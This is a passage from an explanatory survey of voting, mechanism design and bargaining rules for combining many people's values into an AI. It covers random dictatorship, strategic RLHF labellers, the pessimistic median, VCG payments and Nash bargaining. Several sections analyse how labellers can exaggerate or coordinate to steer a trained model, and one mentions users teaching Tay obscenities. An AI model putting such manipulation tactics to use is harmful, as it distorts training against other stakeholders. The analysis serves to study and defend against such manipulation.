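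*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* points out that separate medians can also add up to more than a shared budget. Scaling them down to fit can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose three people divide 100 hours of an AI's time among three tasks, and their ideals are (40, 40, 20), (60, 0, 40) and (0, 60, 40). The median for each task is 40, which makes 120 hours, so scaling down to 100 gives each task about 33. If the person who wants (40, 40, 20) instead reports (50, 50, 0), the medians become 50, 50 and 40, and the scaled shares become about 36, 36 and 29, which is closer to her ideal on every task.

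### Voting on each issue separately

When an issue has only two possible answers, the median vote is the majority's answer. A group can therefore settle a list of yes-or-no questions by majority vote on each. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a broader family, voting by committees, in which each issue has its own list of coalitions large enough to pass it. For example, one issue might need a simple majority and another two thirds.

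These rules are strategyproof if preferences are separable, which means that whether a person wants one item never depends on which other items pass. They can still produce results that nobody would choose. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, and each proposal is worth 5 to a different one of them and −1 to each of the others. Every proposal fails by two votes to one, and everyone ends up with 0. If all three had passed, everyone would have ended up with 3. Members of a parliament would trade votes to get this result, but a rule that considers each issue alone cannot make such trades.

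When preferences are not separable, voters can again gain by lying. Suppose an AI's users vote on whether it should answer questions about dangerous chemicals and whether it should check who is asking. One voter wants answers with checks, a second wants answers without checks, and a third wants neither. Each issue is decided two to one, so the AI answers without checking. The first voter considers this the worst result. If she votes against answering, the AI refuses such questions, which she prefers. *Aggregation* gives a similar reason to doubt that the goals of AI training are separable, since a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

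### Drawing one ballot

Random dictatorship does not require the options to lie on a line or the issues to be separable. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and it then decides the outcome, so a voter can do no better than name her true favourite. She does not need to know how others will vote or how likely her ballot is to be drawn.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem allows lotteries over dictators, and only the lottery that gives every ballot the same chance of being picked treats all voters alike. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, considers this result much more positive than the theorem for rules without chance, because an equal lottery is fair, unlike a fixed dictator. He also notes that a rule can fail Gibbard's test because of contrived and unlikely utilities, so a weaker test might allow rules that rely less on chance.

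The uniqueness result assumes that nobody is indifferent between options, yet most people would have no opinion on many of the questions a governing AI might face. The usual remedy is random serial dictatorship, which puts the voters in random order and lets each in turn keep only her favourites among the remaining options. Voters cannot gain by lying under this rule either, but the rule can produce a lottery when a different one would be better for some people without making anyone worse off. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to indifferent voters can avoid this inefficiency and remain strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

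Protecting minorities also lowers average satisfaction. Brandt gives the example of three people, two of whom prefer *a* to *b*. Majority rule satisfies those two, for an average of 2/3. Under random dictatorship, each of the two has a 2/3 chance of satisfaction and the third person has a 1/3 chance instead of none, for an average of 5/9. The gap between the two averages is wider if people dislike risk.

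The draw may also select something that most people oppose. In the charter election, it has a 65 per cent chance of selecting A or C, and a majority prefers B to either. If one person in a thousand wanted an AI to persecute some group, a single draw to set all the AI's values would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an AI that would do so. Good and bad draws average out over many small decisions, but nothing offsets a bad draw that settles everything permanently. Brandt points out that the problem of an unhappy majority disappears if the probabilities are used as shares, for instance of time or money. This works for a budget, but not for a decision that cannot be divided, such as whether to start a war.

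### Measuring what a model does to people

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a way to keep the incentives of random dictatorship without letting a single random draw decide the outcome. In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, they judged that misreporting is not yet a major problem for chatbots but will probably grow as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

In their model, an AI answers a stream of queries, each with two possible responses. Each response has a list of numerical features. In a choice between two kidney patients, the features might be years on the waiting list and years of life gained from a transplant. The central assumption is linear utility, meaning that each person has a fixed weight for every feature and values a response at the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. The AI has its own weights and is more likely to choose responses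 that score well on them.

The paper summarises everything such an AI does in one list of numbers, its impact. For each query *z*, let α_z be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let *p*_z be the probability that the AI chooses the first. The impact is

ψ = the average over all queries of α_z × (*p*_z − ½).

Suppose the first patient has waited four years longer than the second but would gain two fewer years of life, so α_z is (4, −2). An AI that always chooses the first patient in such cases has an impact of (2, −1). Compared with the average result of a coin toss, the patient it chooses has waited two years longer and would gain one less year of life. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact on each feature multiplied by the weight she gives it. Someone who gives both features a weight of 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who gives waiting a weight of 1 and years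 of life a weight of 3 gets 2 − 3 = −1, so she would be better off if the AI tossed a coin.

This turns the choice of an AI's values into a geometry problem. The achievable impacts form a convex solid with flat faces, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Each impact inside the solid corresponds to one setting of the AI's weights, ignoring differences in weights that never affect an answer.

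### Menus

The paper adapts a general description of strategyproof rules from Barberà and Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it works as if each person always received her favourite impact from a menu that depends only on what the others report.

The five percentages show how a menu works. For the person who wants 60, the other reports are 10, 20, 30 and 90. Under the median rule, she can bring about any result from 20 to 30. Her favourite on that menu is 30, and an honest report gets it for her. Under the mean, she can bring about any result from 30 to 50. She has a reason to lie because her favourite is 50 and an honest report gets her only 42.

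The menu description is exact, but it does not list the rules that satisfy it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that finding an explicit list is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options, so they study particular families of rules.

### A vote on every query

One such family is voting by issues, where each query is an issue. The designer collects people's weights and works out which response each person would choose for each query. A separate rule for each query then turns these votes into a probability for each response. Each rule must be monotone, so that a vote for a response never makes that response less likely, and it must follow a unanimous vote. Simple majority meets both conditions, as does a rule that makes each response's probability equal to its share of the votes.

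The paper's Theorem 2 states that every rule in this family is strategyproof and unanimous. Unanimous means that if everyone has the same values, the AI does what is best by those values. The proof relies on a person's welfare being a sum over queries. On each query, her vote can only push the AI toward the side she votes for, so a true vote is always at least as good as a false one. Her true weights produce the true vote on every query, so no other report can do better. Exaggerating doesn't help her because the rule uses only which response she prefers, not how strongly she prefers it.

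As in the example of the three proposals, the drawback is that the rule cannot take into account a minority caring far more than the majority does.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. Drawing one person and following her on every query has the same expected impact as drawing a new person for each query, which amounts to giving each answer a probability equal to its vote share. By Theorem 3, a single setting of the AI's weights can reproduce this expected impact, and with it everyone's expected welfare. The designer then needs no lottery and no separate model for each person, because the ordinary randomness of the AI's answers replaces the lottery. If the required impact lies on the boundary of the set of achievable impacts, as it does when everyone has the same values, a single model cannot match it exactly but can come as close as the designer likes.

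The three versions have the same averages but different risks. One draw at the start applies one person's values to everybody, while a draw for each query spreads influence over the whole population. The single model also avoids the risk of one initial draw, but it matches the vote shares only on average across the features. On a query that splits people 60 to 40, its probabilities may differ from 60% and 40%. This doesn't change anyone's total welfare if utilities are linear, but it may matter to someone who cares about that query for a reason the features omit.

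### What random dictatorship costs

In theory, the welfare loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit. Suppose 99 people prefer one response by 1 unit each and one person prefers the other by 1,000. Random dictatorship chooses the majority's response 99% of the time, although the majority gains only 99 units in total and the one person loses 1,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any random dictatorship, some set of preferences reduces total welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

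They then measured the loss on real choices from four existing datasets. They fitted weights to each participant's answers and calculated two impacts, one that maximises total welfare and one that results from an equal random dictatorship. For the food data, 19 people connected with a food-rescue charity each made 45 choices about which recipients should get donations. The data on responses from large language models (LLMs) come from 2,387 people. The trolley problems come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom to save in unavoidable accidents. The table gives the share of the best possible gain over coin-tossing that random dictatorship loses. The last column, calculated from the paper's average majority margins, shows how evenly people split on a typical query.

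| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average split |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83 to 17 |
| LLM responses | 26.0% | 80 to 20 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76 to 24 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | about 70 to 30 |

The loss grows as people become more divided, and the food data show that it can occur even when people mostly agree on principles. Participants mostly agreed on which features count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much, and their choices split more evenly than those about LLM responses. The food figure comes from only 19 participants, so it is weak evidence about any wider population.

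These losses come from one strategyproof rule, and another might do better. On a query that splits people 80 to 20, random dictatorship sides with the minority one time in five. A majority vote on each query would never do so, and by Theorem 2 it is also strategyproof, but the experiments do not include it. The comparison also favours the AI that maximises total welfare, because it assumes that people would give that AI honest weights. Such a rule rewards people for exaggerating their weights, just as the mean does. A fair test would compare random dictatorship with what a welfare-maximising AI achieves after people have exaggerated.

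Average welfare also doesn't show how welfare is distributed. In the LLM data, both random dictatorship and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than coin-tossing would. At the highest precision of choice, however, random dictatorship produced the least variation in welfare from person to person in all four datasets. The paper also tests a rule that sets a minimum for each person's welfare and gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This protects people who report honestly, but it gives everyone a reason to overstate how much a decision would hurt them.

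### When utilities are not linear

Linear utility can capture nonlinear effects if the designer adds features. For example, if a tenth year of waiting matters less than the first, the designer can add the square of the waiting time. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squares predicted each person's choices better. It did for 56 of 77 people in the kidney data, but for only 3 of 19 in the food data and 1 of 200 in the trolley data, where there were too few choices per person to fit the extra weights reliably. If the squares mattered, an AI that left them out when maximising total welfare would lose between 0.9 and 4.0 per cent of the achievable welfare.

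These tests measure lost welfare, not whether a person could gain by lying. The proof of Theorem 2 requires a single honest report that casts a person's true vote on every query, which may be impossible if a feature is missing. Suppose someone thinks waiting time should count for young patients but not old ones, and the features include age and waiting time but not their combination. Any weight she gives to waiting time will produce some false votes. The best weight for her depends on which queries are close, and therefore on other people's reports, so she again has a reason to study those reports and adjust her own. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees cover only the approximation when features leave out part of what people care about.

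Adding more features cannot help if the value of one answer depends on the answers to other queries. The model assumes that a person's welfare is an average over separate queries, so it cannot represent a preference for treating like cases alike. For example, two patients with identical records might each compete against a similar rival for a kidney, and one might get it while the other did not, only because the AI's choices are partly random. Someone who cares more about consistency than about which patients come first might prefer either side's policy, applied every time, to an AI that switches between them, so her best report would depend on which policy was already ahead.

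## Training one model on many people's comparisons

In RLHF, labellers compare pairs of responses rather than reporting the weights they give to different features, which developers seldom ask for. Developers pool the comparisons and fit a single score, called the reward, to each response. Of the rules for combining people's values, this is the closest to current practice. Whether labellers can manipulate this rule depends on how they can express the strength of their preferences and on what developers do with the reward.

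### From comparisons to a single reward

The usual method assumes that labellers' choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. If responses *a* and *b* have rewards *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a labeller picks *a* is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

When *a* and *b* have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50 per cent probability that a labeller chooses *a*. The probability rises to 73 per cent if *a*'s reward is one point higher, and to 95 per cent if it is three points higher. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, so if 73 per cent of the labels favour *a*, its reward will be about one point higher than *b*'s. The result is the same whether every labeller chooses *a* 73 per cent of the time or 73 per cent of labellers always choose *a* and the rest always choose *b*, because the formula doesn't include who made each choice.

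Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out in *Distributional Preference Learning* what the reward measures when labellers disagree. They assumed that data is unlimited, that any two responses are equally likely to be compared, and that developers can fit any reward. Under these conditions, the rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which here is the share of labellers who prefer a response to another, averaged over all the other responses.

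Suppose the five voters from the Borda example now label responses A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C, and two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Labels | A's average share | B's average share | C's average share | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |
| Two supporters of A pick C over B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A |

With honest labels, B gets the highest reward even though three of the five labellers prefer A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) lists this kind of conflict with the majority as a known defect of standard reward models. Two supporters of A can reverse the result by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve A.

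The reward also leaves out how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not, in general, contain enough information to rank responses by their average value to people, so no way of processing the comparisons can reliably prevent this harm.

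Their partial remedy is to fit a range of scores to each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and the spread of scores revealed the conflict. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the scores safer. The standard method scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 13 per cent for the best version of the new method. A wide spread shows that labels conflict, but it can't distinguish honest disagreement from lying.

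### A labeller who exaggerates

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models labellers who care about how the trained model will behave. Each of *k* labellers receives a fixed list of response pairs. Each labeller's utility is linear in the features of a response, with a fixed weight for each feature. An honest labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true weights. A strategic labeller picks some other weights and labels as if they were hers.

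In this model, a labeller exaggerates a preference by choosing more consistently. If *a* is worth one point more to her than *b*, her honest labels favour *a* 73 per cent of the time. To make the difference look like ten points, she picks *a* almost every time.

Some training methods estimate each labeller's weights separately and then choose the behaviour with the highest total value across labellers. A labeller can sometimes gain by misreporting her weights. Suppose response *a* scores ½ for detail and ½ for humour, while response *b* scores ¾ for detail and 0 for humour. One labeller gives detail a weight of 1 and humour 0, and the other does the reverse. If both are honest, *a* wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike humour, with a weight of −1, the two weights for humour cancel out and *b* wins by ¾ to ½. By her true weights, *b* is worth ¾ to her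 and *a* only ½.

A single labeller can do far more damage by exaggerating about something nobody cares about. The paper proves this with a construction in which, in round numbers, ten labellers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about rhyme, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about semicolons.

| | Accuracy | Rhyme | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response *a* | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
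| Response *b* | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

With honest labels, *a* wins by 99 to 0.1. But the eleventh labeller labels as if she cared only about semicolons and gave them a weight of 10, the largest the method allows. Response *b* now appears to be worth 100, so the model learns to give it. She gains 0.1, and the other ten lose 99 between them.

This attack works because one labeller can claim weights ten times as large as anyone else's. If developers scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, *b* would appear to be worth only 10 and *a* would win. The lie about humour would still work after scaling. The first labeller's weights would shrink to about 0.71 and −0.71, but *b* would win by 0.53 to 0.50.

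### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and his co-authors also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method with *k* labellers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, or 1 per cent with 100 labellers.

The proof treats training as an election among many possible responses to one prompt. Each of the *k* labellers values her favourite response at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost nothing. Labellers may rank the responses in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategyproof method that doesn't use chance, and that lets at least three responses win, must always choose the favourite of one fixed labeller. Suppose that her favourite is everyone else's last choice and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method still picks her favourite, which has a total value of about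 1, even though her second choice has a total value of almost *k*.

Randomizing the rule does not improve the guarantee. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, a randomized rule that labellers cannot manipulate must be a lottery over dictators and schemes limited to a fixed pair of responses. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A lottery over dictators always picks somebody's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth almost *k*. Schemes limited to a fixed pair rarely help, because with enough responses most pairs exclude the shared second choice.

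The bound limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case, so it does not predict how well the method will usually do. The proof relies on preferences for which compromise is as valuable as possible. In the four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, random dictatorship lost between 16 and 42 per cent of the achievable gain, although three of the datasets had dozens of participants or more.

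### The pessimistic median

To get past the bound, Kleine Buening and his co-authors restrict the kinds of behaviour that the model can choose among. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains her true weights.
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of points.
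4. Train the model to behave in the way that scores best under the least favourable of these medians.

The main assumption is that the model can adjust each feature, on average, without affecting the others. The best behaviour then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if negative. Suppose three labellers give humour weights of 2, 1 and −5. The median is 1, so the model is as funny as it can be, and the third labeller would change nothing by reporting −50 instead. The labellers in effect hold a majority vote on each feature. If developers knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a labeller's best strategy.

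Real features often conflict. For example, an answer cannot be both as thorough and as short as possible. The guarantee then fails. In the earlier example, response *a* has ½ for detail and ½ for humour, and *b* has ¾ and 0. Three labellers have weights for detail and humour of (1, 0.6), (2, 1.2) and (2, 0.1). The medians are 2 and 0.6, so *b* wins 1.5 to 1.3. But the first labeller prefers *a*, because she values it at 0.8 and *b* at 0.75. If she reports 1.2 for humour, the humour median rises to 1.2 and *a* wins 1.6 to 1.5.

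Even when the assumption holds, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because developers must estimate weights from a limited number of labels. A labeller who likes humour only slightly may exaggerate so that noise doesn't make her appear to dislike it. This sort of exaggeration does not weaken the paper's welfare guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that a labeller can gain by any misreport is a constant times

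κ √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*),

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some behaviour that the model might adopt. She can't influence κ, because it depends on which pairs she sees and not on how she labels them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, if the new pairs are as informative as the old ones.

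The algorithm's guaranteed welfare is close to the best possible when there are many labellers and many more comparisons. With *k* labellers who each make *n* comparisons, one part of the possible loss is proportional to √(*d*/*k*), so it shrinks as labellers join. The other part is proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), so doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part steady.

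The first part of this guarantee needs a further condition, because the proof treats the median of many labellers' weights as close to their mean. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. Suppose 60 per cent of people give humour a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −2. However many labellers take part, the median will tend to be 1 while the mean is about −0.2. The model would then be as funny as possible, even though average welfare would be highest if it were as unfunny as possible. The paper supports the algorithm with proofs and no experiments, so it doesn't show how much these conditions matter with real labels.

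### When labellers can only pick a side

A result from 2026 seems to contradict the finding that RLHF rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied the ordinary method, which pools all labels without estimating each person's weights. They assumed that utilities are linear and that labellers compare the same mix of response pairs as the model will later choose between. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that draws a labeller at random for each query and copies her choice.

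If labellers always pick the response they prefer, this lottery is equivalent to an issue-by-issue vote in which each response's probability equals its share of the votes. Such a vote is strategyproof. If each labeller also supplies the same share of the labels for every query, the result is a random dictatorship.

The two papers agree once we account for what each counts as an honest label. Kleine Buening and his co-authors assume that honest labellers waver, so a labeller can exaggerate by wavering less. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same incentive in the pooled method. As long as honest labels waver, a labeller always gains by acting as if her weights were larger, and she gains more the larger she makes them, up to the limit where she picks her preferred response every time. If everyone does this, nobody can exaggerate further, and a labeller who switches sides on a query only hurts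 herself. RLHF then becomes the issue-by-issue vote. The difference between the two shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive.

Many people would call a perfectly consistent labeller honest, because labellers are normally asked to pick the better response and nobody expects them to pick the worse one 27 times in 100. Inconsistency may come from haste or doubt, which a labeller can reduce by taking more care. The effect on the aggregate is still odd, because a careful labeller with mild preferences can have more influence than a careless one with strong preferences.

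The strategyproof result also depends on how developers use the reward. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the AI chooses between two responses at random, with the higher-scoring one more likely to be chosen. Suppose the AI in the Borda example does this and has to choose between each pair of responses equally often. A supporter of A who falsely labels C as better than B then lowers her own welfare overall, because her label counts only as a vote for C against B. But if the AI always gives the response with the highest reward of the three, the same lie can make it give A. Training that pushes a model hard towards the highest reward among many possible responses is closer to the second case, so labellers who only say which of two responses is better may still have a reason to lie.

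### Weighting labellers by their accuracy

Developers could instead give more influence to labellers who prove to be right. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for training that proceeds in rounds. For each pair of responses, a labeller states the probability that the first is better. Developers train the model on a weighted average of these probabilities, release it, and learn from customers' experience which response was in fact better. They then update each labeller's weight:

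new weight = old weight × (1 − α × her average squared error),

where α sets how quickly inaccurate labellers lose influence. A labeller who wants as much weight as possible should report what she believes. If she thinks the first response has a 70 per cent chance of being better, reporting 70 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.21, and exaggerating to 100 per cent raises it to 0.30.

Hao and Duan prove that their method's average error per round approaches that of the best single labeller as the number of rounds grows. Neither a plain average nor a median has this guarantee. The median also isn't truthful in their model, because labellers there want their own report chosen, whatever the result. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the weights came to match the labellers' accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*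 (2026) applies a similar approach to workers who seek either influence or payment.

This approach suits questions that experience can settle, such as which of two summaries customers find more useful, but it suits conflicts of values much less well. If a labeller thinks customers want something harmful and labels by her own values, her labels will get less weight, so she has a reason to predict the customers' verdict instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labellers care about what the model does, not about their weight in an average. Someone with a political aim could label accurately for months to build up weight, then use it on the few questions that matter to her.

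### Charging people for their influence

Economists have a standard way to make honesty pay even when people care about the result, which is to charge each person for the effect she has on everyone else. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) traces this Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to three papers published between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports how much every option is worth to her in money, and the rule picks the option *c* with the highest total. Writing *v*ⱼ(*x*) for the value that person *j* reports for option *x*, person *i* pays

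*p*ᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*c*).

The first term is the highest total value the others could have had if her wishes had not counted, and the second is the total they get now. Suppose three people share a chatbot and must choose its manner. The table shows how much each manner is worth to each person, in dollars.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Frank | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 40 | 0 | 15 |
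| Ben | 0 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 35 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 115 | 90 | |

The balanced chatbot wins. Without Ann, the other two would have chosen the frank one, which is worth 90 to them, while the balanced one is worth 75. Ann pays the difference of 15 and comes out 25 ahead. If she claims that the cautious chatbot is worth 200 to her, it wins, but she must pay 90 for something worth only 70 to her.

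Lying cannot help any of the three. After paying, Ann is left with her own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a sum that her report doesn't affect. She therefore does best when the rule picks the option with the highest total of her true value and the others' reported values. If she reports honestly, the rule picks that option.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this scheme to groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward for every possible response. The provider maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. Without payments, a group almost always gains by lying. For example, a group that puts some value on every response but likes some more than others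 can gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

Under the payment rule, each group pays the difference between the total reward the other groups would get from a model trained without that group and the total they get from the actual model, with the penalty included in both totals. A group then always does best by reporting its size and rewards truthfully. If errors in measuring a reward never exceed ε, a group of *w* people can gain at most 2*w*ε by misreporting its reward.

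Calculating the payments exactly takes one extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee of honesty. It can also stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty, but the provider may then have to pay some groups.

The researchers tested the scheme on versions of Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. In one test, a simulated group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with one that wanted humour. In another, the two groups wanted summaries with different qualities. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences with the other group. With payments, a group did best in every case by reporting honestly. These tests confirm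 that the incentives work as calculated for two simple kinds of lie, but they do not show how people would respond to the charges.

The scheme assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose Ann's feelings are the same as before, but she is now so rich that she would pay ten times as much for each option. The cautious chatbot is now worth 700 to her, so it beats the balanced one by 700 to 475. She pays 90, and the other two get nothing they value. Sun and colleagues limit this effect by putting all groups' rewards on the same scale, so a rich group can't simply state higher values, though it can still overstate its size. If money matters half as much to a group as the scheme assumes, the group does best to claim twice its true size, if the provider allows sizes that large.

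The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If Ben and Cara each claim that the frank chatbot is worth 200 to them, it wins with a total of 400. It would still win if either one of them were removed, so neither pays anything, and both get their favourite while Ann is left worse off. The proof that honesty is the best strategy applies only to people who act alone. States or parties competing over a powerful AI would have strong reason to coordinate.

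The money is hard to use safely. If Ben and Cara split Ann's 15 dollars, Ben can raise his share by claiming that the frank chatbot is worth 60 to him instead of 50. The balanced one still wins, but Ann now pays 25. If the provider keeps the money, it profits from disagreement among its customers, and when they all agree it collects nothing towards the cost of training. A fixed fee would cover that cost without tempting anyone to lie, but some groups might then be better off not taking part. There is little room for a better payment rule, because Sun and colleagues prove that, for common forms of the penalty, any other rule that makes honesty the best strategy differs from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect.

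### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these papers documents a labeller who lied to steer a deployed model. Hao and Duan argue by analogy with people who rate things from 0 to 10, who may give an extreme score to pull the average towards their own view, and with weather forecasters, who have overstated the chance of rain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists strategic labelling as an unsolved problem.

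The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that labellers are honest. A false label looks the same as a sincere minority opinion, and a developer who pools labels without recording who gave them cannot check whether one person's answers are consistent. Paid labellers have little reason to lie, since each supplies a small share of the data and may lose work if a supervisor notices odd answers. But users who rate a chatbot's responses for free risk less and can organise in large numbers, as the people who taught Tay obscenities did in 2016.

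## Bargaining among delegates

Charging people for their influence can give them a reason to report their values honestly, but it favours the rich. An AI could instead work out what deal people would strike if they negotiated, or if delegates negotiated for them, and carry it out. Concessions would take the place of money, as when members of a parliament trade votes. But people can manipulate a bargaining rule too, and some versions reward them for wanting to hurt others.

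### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard bargaining rule in 1950. It needs to know how much each person values every possible deal, and how well off she would be if the talks failed. Economists call the result of failed talks the disagreement point. Write *u*ᵢ(*x*) for the value of deal *x* to person *i*, and *d*ᵢ for the value to her of the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

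(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ).

Multiplying the gains favours balanced deals, since gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9. A weighted version raises each gain to a power so larger groups can have more influence.

A delegate can gain by lying about how her values compare with one another, but not by inflating them all equally. If she multiplies them all by ten, the product for every deal also rises tenfold, so the same deal wins.

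Suppose two people must divide one unit of some good, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Both truly value a share *x* at √*x*. If both are honest, the rule maximises √*x* × √(1 − *x*) and each gets 1/2. If one of them claims to value her share at *x*, the rule maximises *x* × √(1 − *x*). This product peaks where 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so she gets 2/3. The true value of her share rises from 0.71 to 0.82, while the other person's falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

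The lie works because the rule gives less to people who fear risk. Someone with square-root values gets half the possible benefit from the first quarter of the good, so she would rather settle for a small share than gamble on a large one. Claiming that every bit is worth the same to her makes her seem a tougher negotiator.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) describes a general result that Crawford and Varian published in 1979. It assumes that everyone knows how the bargainers rank the possible shares, and that nobody may claim that extra units become more valuable to her as her share grows. Each bargainer then does best to claim the values that make her look least afraid of risk, whatever the other claims. With a single good, both claim linear values and each gets half. If one of them is really more cautious, she would have received less than half had both been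 honest, so the misreporting removes her disadvantage.

### Lying about several goods

When there is more than one good, people can also lie about which they prefer, and the best lie depends on what the others report. Suppose farmers and engineers are dividing a stock of land and a stock of computers, and both groups get nothing if they can't agree on a division. The farmers value all the land at 2 and all the computers at 1, while the engineers value all the land at 1 and all the computers at 2.

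| Reports | Farmers get | Engineers get | True value to farmers | True value to engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | All the land | All the computers | 2 | 2 |
| Farmers claim the land is worth 0.6 and the computers 1 | All the land, 20% of the computers | 80% of the computers | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Farmers claim the land is worth 0.4 and the computers 1 | 75% of the computers | All the land, 25% of the computers | 0.75 | 1.5 |
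| Farmers claim 0.6 and 1, engineers claim 1 and 0.6 | All the computers | All the land | 1 | 1 |

The farmers understate how much they value the land so that they seem to deserve compensation for accepting it. If they understate it too much, they lose the land. If the engineers also understate how much they value the good they prefer, each side ends up with the good it wants less.

Some combinations of lies are harmless. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people who divide any number of goods and may misstate their values. He compared the results with a market in which both people have equal incomes and act on their true values, and prices adjust until all the goods are sold. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, he showed that the market result is always one possible equilibrium of the misreporting game, meaning that neither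 person could gain by changing only her own report. In the example, both sides would claim that land and computers are equally valuable. Many divisions would then tie, and the two sides could break the tie by taking the goods they really want.

This is less reassuring for a decision about an AI's values, because everyone would have to live under the same ones. Economists call something shared in this way a public good. Kıbrıs found that bargaining over a public good can have bad equilibria even with two people, unless their preferences meet a further condition. In one of his examples, the bargainers settle on one result even though another would be better for both.

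### If the talks fail

The disagreement point strongly affects the deal. Suppose two people divide one unit and really do have linear values. The first person's share is then

(1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

If two people are dividing one unit and neither has anything to fall back on, each gets half. If the first could secure 0.2 on her own, she gets 0.6. She also gets 0.6 if she can make the second person 0.2 worse off when they fail to agree. Threatening the other side therefore helps her as much as improving her own alternatives.

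In a wage dispute, failed talks might lead to a strike. When an AI only imagines the negotiation, nothing in particular would happen if it failed, so a designer has to choose the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if the parties don't agree. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) list several candidates: the worst available result for each party, a random dictatorship in which one party drawn by lot decides, or something outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. They find no compelling reason to prefer any of these.

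### The moral parliament

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were writing about a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested that such a person imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows their decision. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the idea to disagreements among people. In its example, an animal-rights activist should not need to seize control of an AI to protect animals. If most people care little about hurting animals, a small group that cares a great deal could trade away its influence on other questions to prevent it.

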